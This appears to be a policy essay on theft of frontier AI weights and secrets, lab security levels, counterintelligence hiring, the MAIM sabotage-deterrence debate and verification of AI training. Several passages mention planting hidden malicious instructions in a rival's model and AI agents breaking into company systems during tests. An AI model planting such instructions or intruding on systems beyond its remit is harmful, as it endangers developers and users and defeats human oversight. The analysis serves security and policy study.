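The average lead of 8.4 months can mislead, because the developer's real lead is either 12 months or three. If it needs six months to make its next system safe, it has a 60% chance of getting enough time and a 40% chance of getting half of what it needs. If the theft goes unnoticed, the developer will not know which lead it has.

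After the theft, the two sides may not advance at the same speed. A thief with fewer chips will fall behind again, and faster if AI has sped up the leader's research. The next table shows how long the leader takes to regain its original lead, with progress measured in months at the ordinary speed. The leader has nine months of progress to regain. If it moves at ordinary speed and the thief at half that speed, the gap grows by half a month every month, so regaining the nine months takes 18 months.

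| Thief's speed compared with the leader's | Leader at ordinary speed | Leader at 3 times that speed | Leader at 10 times that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | Never | Never |
| 90% | 90 months | 30 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 6 months | 1.8 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 3.3 months | 1 month |

Theft matters most when the thief has nearly as many chips as the leader. It hardly matters when the thief has very few chips and the leader is moving at ten times the ordinary speed, because the effect is gone in a month. But a month could be long enough for the thief to do something dangerous with the model, such as attack the leader's computers.

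The thief's speed depends on more than its chips. It may have better engineers than the leader or take fewer precautions. It could also steal again. If it stole every new model within three months of completion, the leader would never get far ahead, no matter how many chips the leader had.

### Should anyone race for a prize that a rival can steal?

States would race for superintelligence to get far ahead of their rivals. If a rival can steal the leader's work, the leader will not stay far ahead, and it will have taken the risks of a race for very little benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as one reason not to race. They admit it isn't conclusive, because AI may help defenders more than attackers.

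*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reaches a similar conclusion with less emphasis on theft. It argues that published research, falling costs and staff who change jobs would erode a lead even if better security prevented all theft. A government that drops safety rules to get ahead therefore accepts lasting dangers for an advantage of a few months.

Aschenbrenner has the same fear of theft and concludes that the United States should secure its laboratories and keep developing AI. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would mean a desperate race with no time for safety. He accepts that security would slow research, but argues that a country is better off advancing at 90% of full speed and keeping its discoveries than advancing at full speed and having them all stolen.

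The worked example supports him if the security is effective. A year at 90% speed sets the leader back 1.2 months, so its lead without a theft is 10.8 months. If the precautions cut the chance of theft from 40% to 10%, the expected lead is about 10 months, compared with 8.4 months without them. They are worth the delay if they cut the chance of theft below about 31%.

Aschenbrenner himself doubts that companies can manage this alone. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. If that is right, his advice and that of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are the same until such a project exists, because a company that races before then is probably also advancing China's AI.

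In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that American developers were working on the methods that would follow ordinary language models, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He expected China to be stuck without them. Seven months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a method of that kind. Public evidence does not settle whether DeepSeek worked it out independently or relied on leaks or distillation. If DeepSeek worked it out independently, perfect secrecy would have gained the American developers a few months instead of years. If it relied on leaks or distillation, Aschenbrenner was right about the danger.

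The argument against racing is weakest if AI progress becomes very fast. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, the leader has three months to disable its rival. A rival that needed those three months to get a stolen model working would be too late. The argument also assumes that the rival has enough chips to use what it steals.

The possibility of theft also weakens one reason for racing, the fear of falling hopelessly behind, because a state that could steal the winner's model would have less need to build its own. But few governments would stake their security on a theft that might fail. The United States would have particular reason not to if Arnold is right that Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate than American ones.

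A successful theft may make the rest of the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if both sides know each other's capability and enmity is at its maximum, a theft that cuts their capability gap from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 90%. If enmity started lower, the theft would probably increase that as well.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast of a weight theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese leaders believe their spies can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so they must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a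 better one.

In the scenario "AI 2027", China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which the American company OpenBrain improves its methods. OpenBrain notices the theft almost at once. The American president orders cyberattacks on OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces towards Taiwan, and American military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

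Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, sets out the assumptions behind the theft. He expects American developers to be able to keep out criminal gangs by 2026, but to need about another year and a great deal of government help to keep out the most capable states. He also assumes that 0.5% of the employees with access to important secrets were already leaking them to China in 2024, and that this rises to 1% in 2026, or 20 of the 2,000 such employees he expects by then.

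Dean bases the lower percentage roughly on the proportion of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. The comparison is doubtful because most of the atomic spies were communists who wanted to help the Soviet Union, and no foreign government now has a similar following among American scientists. But money may be a stronger motive than it was then, because an employee who sells a company's secrets usually risks less than someone who gave away secrets about the bomb in wartime. Dean also polled people at AI security workshops, and most of them expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. People at such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most.

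AI 2027 nearly had China steal a later model as well. Its authors left this out partly because OpenBrain would be much harder to steal from a second time, and partly because China was by then only two or three months behind and had less to gain. They have also become less sure of the dates. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, though they still thought 2027 was a serious possibility.

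In the scenario, theft shortens China's lag but doesn't close the gap in ability. By June 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's overall progress about five times as fast as normal, so a lag of two or three months equals 10 to 15 months of ordinary progress. Before the theft, research ran much closer to its normal speed, so China's six-month lag amounted to far less. Still, China would have fallen much further behind without the stolen model, Agent-2.

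AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes another successful theft of Agent-2, this time in a world with several strong American companies. DeepCent is again more than six months behind before it steals the model. But OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors, so its overall lead would be small even without the theft.

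## What does protection against spies cost a developer?

Better security would stop some of the thefts that these scenarios describe, but it costs money. Guarding secrets closely also slows a developer's research, puts off some of the people it wants to hire, and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether its systems are safe.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each should stop.

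| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, monitoring of staff |
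| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, specialised hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Secure sites and counterintelligence help from a government |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. Leading countries can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but they give top priority to only a handful of targets. A developer that seemed close to superintelligence would presumably be one of them.

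The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do but agreed much less about what states can do.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic secrets. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. It might therefore aim for level 4 on its weights and settle for level 2 on its methods.

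### What developers have promised and reached

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It said the standard had more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard was designed to protect against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against states that target Anthropic specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. The standard is roughly SL3 without part of the protection against insiders.

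In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend security of about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for future models and did not show what level the company had reached, which outsiders have no reliable way to check.

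Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. Some of them would benefit if developers took the paper's advice, because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already exists, but building data centres that meet it will be much harder than writing it.

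### How the protection works

The simplest protection is to let fewer people know a secret. By Dean's figure for 2024, each employee who knows an important secret has a 0.5% chance of being a leaker. If those chances are independent, a secret known to 2,000 people is almost certain to get out. The chance of a leak falls to 63% if 200 people know the secret and to 10% if 20 do.

Compartmentalisation gives each employee access only to what their work needs. At the second level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, this is an informal habit. At the third, the developer keeps a list of who belongs to each compartment and monitors what passes between them. At the fourth, the computers enforce the separation, so even an administrator in one compartment cannot read another compartment's files.

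Vetting is meant to keep spies out and to identify employees whom somebody might bribe or blackmail. Companies normally check only criminal records and previous jobs. A government security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts, drug use and sometimes treatment for mental illness. Gekker and colleagues suggest adapting parts of this system for AI staff and repeating the checks as people's circumstances change. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic says it has been a target of people "seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue.

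Isolating hardware means keeping a model's weights on machines with few or no outside connections. This is easiest for a model that nobody outside the company uses. A commercial model has to serve customers over the internet, which limits how far its owner can isolate it.

### The hiring of former intelligence officers

AI companies have also begun to employ counterintelligence staff, whose job is to find and stop spies. The table shows how many people each company hired for this work, according to figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

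| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

These are new hires, so they do not show how many such staff each company has. Part of the increase may come from companies describing the work more openly, since AI developers have had explicit counterintelligence jobs for only a few years.

Several of the recruits had been senior officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024. In 2025 it appointed as head of corporate security Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. A company might want such people because they know how spies work or because they have contacts in Washington.

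The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters story, puts most counterintelligence salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. Even if all 33 of Anthropic's recruits earned $500,000, their salaries would total $16.5 million a year, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Security measures also limit where staff can go. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles, and that most Meta staff cannot enter the building where its superintelligence team works.

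Security staff have less control over executives than over other employees. A recruiter told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" over an executive's private life. Aernout Reijmer, the former security chief of the chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90% of companies completely ignore the danger of a spy befriending an executive.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Much of this hiring is recent, but some employees had wanted stronger security long before. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation reported that OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some employees came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

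One complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Leopold Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo on the subject "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

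*America's Superintelligence Project* reports a very similar joke from an anonymous researcher at an unnamed developer. Both jokes may well have come from the same company, so they should not count as independent evidence. The paper also reports claims by other insiders that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but no public evidence supports this.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access limits, that the main store does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive in charge of product development moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

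The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the complaints are largely about the past, while OpenAI's reply mainly describes current practice. The transfer of so many engineers suggests that OpenAI itself saw a lot to fix.

### Slower research

The main drawback is slower product development, because those engineers are not building products while they work on security. Giving engineers access to other teams' code makes the code easier to steal, but also lets them reuse it or spot its mistakes. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

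The restrictions grow quickly at the higher levels. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow remote work only from approved places, restrict foreign travel, require staff to report certain relationships, and have the company review what staff publish. Many AI researchers come from universities, where open discussion is normal, and some would rather work for a competitor than accept such rules.

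Nobody has published a good measurement of how much these security measures slow research. Aschenbrenner's figure of 90% of full speed was an illustration, and the actual loss may be much less than 10% at SL2 and much more at SL5.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Vetting can drive away people who have done nothing wrong. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats the large number of Chinese nationals at American developers as a major weakness. Its reason is that China's government can put pressure on people with relatives or money there, which is true but does not make most of these employees spies.

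Suppose 10 of a developer's 2,000 employees are spies. A screening programme flags eight of them, but it also flags 5% of the innocent employees, or about 100 people. More than nine in ten of the people flagged are innocent. If the company dismisses everyone flagged, it loses about 100 innocent employees and still has two spies.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in 2018, is the best-known recent case of such suspicion. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that almost 90% of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers the theft of trade secrets. In many of the others, prosecutors accused researchers of failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. One of these researchers, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more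 than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him.

In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and most people who think about emigrating never do it. But even a few departures can matter. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom it suspected of communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

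A developer can reduce this harm by applying the same checks to everyone with the same access and by acting on what people do. It can't remove the harm entirely, because any check on foreign contacts will affect immigrants most.

### The test of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project used most of these protections and still failed to keep its main secret from the Soviet Union. General Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security", and most of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know that they were producing material for a bomb. But at Los Alamos the director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let scientists from different groups discuss their work, because he thought they would solve problems faster. Fuchs and Hall, who spied for the Soviet Union, both worked at Los Alamos, where the project's scientists shared secrets most freely.

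Vetting on the Manhattan Project was weak because the project could not be choosy about its scientists. Groves ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer despite his communist friends and relatives, and he relied on British assurances about Fuchs. The FBI and army intelligence split the job of finding spies, but they distrusted each other.

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that the Manhattan Project's security system was meant to keep the bomb secret from the enemy, from allies such as the Soviet Union, and from the American public and Congress, which might have cut the funding. It kept the secret from the enemy and from the public and Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. Harry Truman learned what the project was for only when he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet intelligence had known about it for years.

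Compartmentalisation also slowed the work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what their calculations were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times as fast. This is an anecdote, and the soldiers had also found a better way to organise the calculations, but it suggests that people do better work when they know its purpose.

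In this case, compartmentalisation did limit spies elsewhere in the project, who could report only on their own parts of it, and Germany seems to have learned very little. But it works badly against a spy whose job requires knowing the secret.

### When secrecy hides danger

Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, found workers storing uranium solution in quantities that might have started a chain reaction. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that a much smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, which security rules had kept from the people handling the material.

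When an AI developer compartmentalises its work, a safety researcher who cannot see how a model was trained may miss the reason for its odd behaviour, and two teams may each notice only half of a problem. Outside testers might catch what staff miss, but each tester with deep access is another person who could leak information or be hacked. A developer that wants to avoid criticism can also use security as an excuse to keep testers out.

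Rules against leaks can silence people who want to warn the public. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports one anonymous former researcher's claim that developers were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. But in 2024 OpenAI publicly released former employees from agreements that had barred them from criticising the company, after the press revealed that they could lose their shares if they refused to sign. Those agreements protected the company's reputation more than its technology.

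The conflict is sharpest if a developer treats everything as secret. It could instead keep its training methods confidential, publish what its models can do and how they have failed, and let inspectors work on its premises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a protected channel for whistleblowers among their level 2 measures, so they evidently do not regard it as a threat to security. But some facts are both important for safety and dangerous to publish. A regulator should be interested to learn that a model can do most of an AI researcher's job, but publishing this would also show a foreign state that the model is worth stealing.

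### Why developers spend too little

A developer pays the whole cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a security programme costs $400 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 30% to 10%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The programme prevents an average of $2 billion in losses a year, but only $200 million of that would have fallen on the developer.

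In a close race, the developer has another reason to refuse. If security delays its products, it will lose customers to competitors that spend less on security. The table adds an assumed $300 million a year for this loss, unless competitors have to take the same precautions.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost to developer | Yearly saving to developer | Result for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone | $700 million | $200 million | Loses $500 million |
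| The law binds its competitors too | $400 million | $200 million | Loses $200 million |
| The law binds them all and the state pays half | $200 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| It acts alone but must pay for all harm from a theft | $700 million | $2 billion | Gains $1.3 billion |

The numbers are invented, but *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that a former OpenAI researcher described the same incentive. He guessed that the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated it and did not care, because nobody would fire them for bad security, but they would lose their power if they fell behind. He said he had no direct knowledge of what they were thinking.

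A close race also makes one developer's security less useful to the public. If three developers have almost equally good models, a thief needs to steal from only one. If each has a 30% chance of theft, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 66%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 56%. If all three do so, it falls to 27%.

Regulation deals best with this problem because it binds every developer in the country. It would not bind foreign competitors, and a badly written rule could make companies fill in forms instead of improving their defences. Subsidies avoid some of the resentment, but a company might take money for work it would have done anyway. Liability is less attractive than it looks in the table, because a victim would have to discover the theft and prove the harm, and a bankrupt developer could not pay.

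A government can also provide things that companies cannot buy. Gekker and colleagues mention secret intelligence about foreign hackers, secure sites, and teams that test a developer's defences with state-level skills. They suggest that the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, could host some AI development.

Full state control of AI development would remove the need to attract customers and let the government impose security clearances and criminal penalties for leaks. But Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was under state control. A single national project would hold the most valuable secrets in one place, so a well-placed spy could learn more there than at any single company now. Outsiders would also have fewer chances to examine the project's safety.

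### AI as burglar and guard

AI is making it easier to break into computer systems. The security company Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main store of code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to make similar attacks less likely. That summer, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

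Another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said in October it had got into Anthropic's systems and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic described the loss as some business contacts and basic account records, which sounds much less serious. Cathedral did not say it had used AI, and security companies gain publicity from such claims. But if three researchers with a commercial model can do what once took a larger team, RAND's security levels will become harder to meet. A developer that meets SL3 today could fall below it without changing its defences, because criminals would have abilities that only states used to have.

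AI also helps intruders and insiders find information. OpenAI's main code store was so large and confusing that it may have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can search it quickly. According to a court filing, Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, used the company's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such tools can show employees material from compartments they are not allowed to enter. At level 4, these researchers would forbid coding assistants that run on someone else's computers, which would be a serious loss for engineers who now rely on them.

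Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 61%. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that the browser's maker, Mozilla, had rated 14 of them highly serious. Claude was much worse at turning the flaws into working attacks, which favoured defenders at the time, but that advantage may not last as models improve.

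This evidence is about flaws in software, and AI may do less against spies who have legitimate access. A program can detect that an employee is downloading unusual files, but not that the employee is describing a training method to a friend over dinner. AI could also help by doing more of the research, since a developer that needed 200 researchers instead of 2,000 would have fewer people to vet. The developer would then have to worry more about its AI systems, which would have access to most of its secrets.

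Unlike most targets of hacking, an AI developer can test its defences with its newest model before anyone else can use that model. The developer loses this advantage if somebody steals the model, since the thief can then use it to plan the next break-in.

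## Can mutual surveillance keep a race stable?

Some strategists think a race would be safer if each state could see what the others were building and wreck it if necessary, although developers guard their secrets on the assumption that a rival's spies can only do harm. Other strategists would rely more on agreed inspections, which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted for some of their missiles.

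### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state bids for dominance if four premises hold: states can see a rival's bid, they can disable it, they are willing to do so, and everyone knows this in advance.

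Under MAIM, a state would strike before its rival built superintelligence, whereas a nuclear power threatens to strike back. The state would start by covertly interfering, perhaps with a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes if the rival continued. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would be tempted to sabotage a bid for superintelligence even without MAIM, and that MAIM would make this less chaotic by adding clear warnings, talks about limits and inspections.

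### Seeing the bid

The main example of a bid for dominance in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, objects that AI will take over research gradually. A developer could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Once the recursion was obvious, rivals might not have time to stop it.

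MIRI adds that even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, so foreign spies have little chance of doing so. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to detect the activity it is threatening to punish, and the threat isn't credible without them.

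Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the American power grid to find out where the limit is. But an attacker that blacks out a country knows what it has done, while a developer that gives its AI slightly more of the research may not realise that it has crossed a line. A vague threat also increases the risk of the false alarms that Arnold described in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits.

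### Stopping the project

Sabotage looks feasible now because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, a few chip suppliers and companies with weak security, but it may only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often secretly sabotaged each other, and both projects have continued more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild its data centres, bury them or spread training over many sites.

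A delay may not deter a state that thinks the prize is enormous. Suppose its leaders value dominance at 100 and expect to lose 10 from sabotage. If sabotage cuts their chance of success from 60% to 20%, they still gain 10 on average by pursuing dominance. It stops being worthwhile only if the chance falls below 10%. MIRI concludes that the deterring state would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI as well, which would be much more likely to start a war.

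Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and if it refused all inspections, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. Sabotage might also work without destroying anything. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious instructions in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then not dare to use the model for military purposes. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article also counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

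### Daring to attack

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. They say the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders would have to risk war now to prevent domination that might never come. They would also be attacking an activity that most people regard as legitimate business.

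Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and risk the attack. This objection is convincing if the threat covers all advanced AI. But if the threat covers only fully automated research, a state that gives in can keep its commercial models and data centres, so it has much more to lose by defying the threat.

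Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They expect more people to accept this as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but it would have to change before somebody tried to build superintelligence.

### Knowing who did what

A threat works only if the other side believes it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney also worry that AI could imitate another country's hackers so well that nobody could tell who was behind an attack.

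Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who is responsible for an attack. A developer that expects somebody to sabotage a dangerous project has reason to avoid the project, even if it could never identify the culprit. This is true of deterrence but leaves out what happens after an attack. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and more reason than China to damage everyone else's. If Russia corrupted an American training run and Washington blamed Beijing, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country.

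### The odds of MAIM

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months at about 25%, which he gets by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks causing that much delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%, so the calculation mainly shows that MAIM depends on several uncertain conditions all being met.

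Supporters of MAIM also have to accept that developers will stay vulnerable to rivals. Delaney lists measures that would suit them, including building data centres far from cities and not pursuing RAND's highest security level, so that rivals can monitor developers and cyberattacks will work. But if the most capable states can sabotage a developer, they can also steal its weights.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They would make the AI industry resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Submarines, the usual example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither side had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive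 war. Resilience makes sabotage less tempting, but it does not reassure a state that fears what its rival will do after winning the race.

### From Open Skies to spy satellites

A state can also reassure its rivals by letting them observe it. In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's planes photograph them. Khrushchev rejected the proposal, known as Open Skies, as a scheme for espionage.

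The Soviet Union had more to lose than the United States from the mutual aerial surveillance proposed under Open Skies. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from maps and newspapers, while American officials knew little about Soviet bases. Aerial photographs would also have shown that the Soviet Union was bluffing about the size of its bomber fleet, which had led Americans to fear a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union refused the proposal, but within a year the American U-2 was flying over its territory without permission.

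The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban spying from space, but dropped this demand in 1963, once it had spy satellites of its own. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", in practice its own satellites and other sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or obstruct it through deliberate concealment. Neither text mentioned satellites, and the United States did not officially admit until 1978 that it took photographs from space.

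The promise was valuable because it committed both sides to tolerating a form of spying. They did not have to trust each other or stop competing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue in arms control talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the 1972 treaty.

The SALT I interim agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to many of their missiles. A treaty that capped AI chips could similarly push developers to improve their training methods, which satellites can't see. A promise by the United States and China not to disguise their data centres would still be useful, since large ones are hard to hide anyway.

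### Why inspection agreements are rare

Arms races waste money, so rivals could both gain by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that they help an enemy attack it.

Suppose inspections range from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 10, where they see everything. If one state needs at least level 4 to detect cheating and the other becomes vulnerable above level 6, any level from 4 to 6 works. But if the other state becomes vulnerable above level 3, no agreement can work, even if both sides want one.

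The 1972 agreements met both conditions. Satellites showed how many launchers each side had, but knowing where they were did not allow either side to destroy them all, especially those on submarines. Coe and Vaynman include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War among their contrary cases. United Nations inspectors were looking for forbidden weapons, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, some of which protected Saddam Hussein. He therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he was hiding weapons.

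Coe and Vaynman also study the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War rivals. They calculate that their three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, but it can't explain every failure to reach an agreement. Governments also refuse agreements because they expect to win the race, and a government that wants to keep cheating can claim to fear spies.

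### Inspecting AI without learning its secrets

The trade-off is severe for AI. An inspector who wants to know whether a data centre is training a forbidden model has to learn something about what its chips are computing, and might discover a valuable training method. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems. The same chips can train a customer service model or a cyberweapon, and an inspector in a commercial data centre could come across the secrets of many other businesses.

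Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. They designed "information barriers", devices that would measure a warhead and show the inspector only a green or red light. An AI version might work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of it, along with fingerprints of the data and code. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, but does not reveal the contents.
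2. The inspector picks some stretches of the training at random.
3. A sealed computer at the site, built so that neither side can secretly alter it, repeats those stretches.
4. The computer reports only whether the results match the fingerprints and whether the training stayed within the agreed limits.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in which inspectors check random stretches of a developer's declared training. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Shavit and two colleagues tested part of the scheme on small language models. It covers only declared training, so inspectors would still need other ways to find hidden chips.

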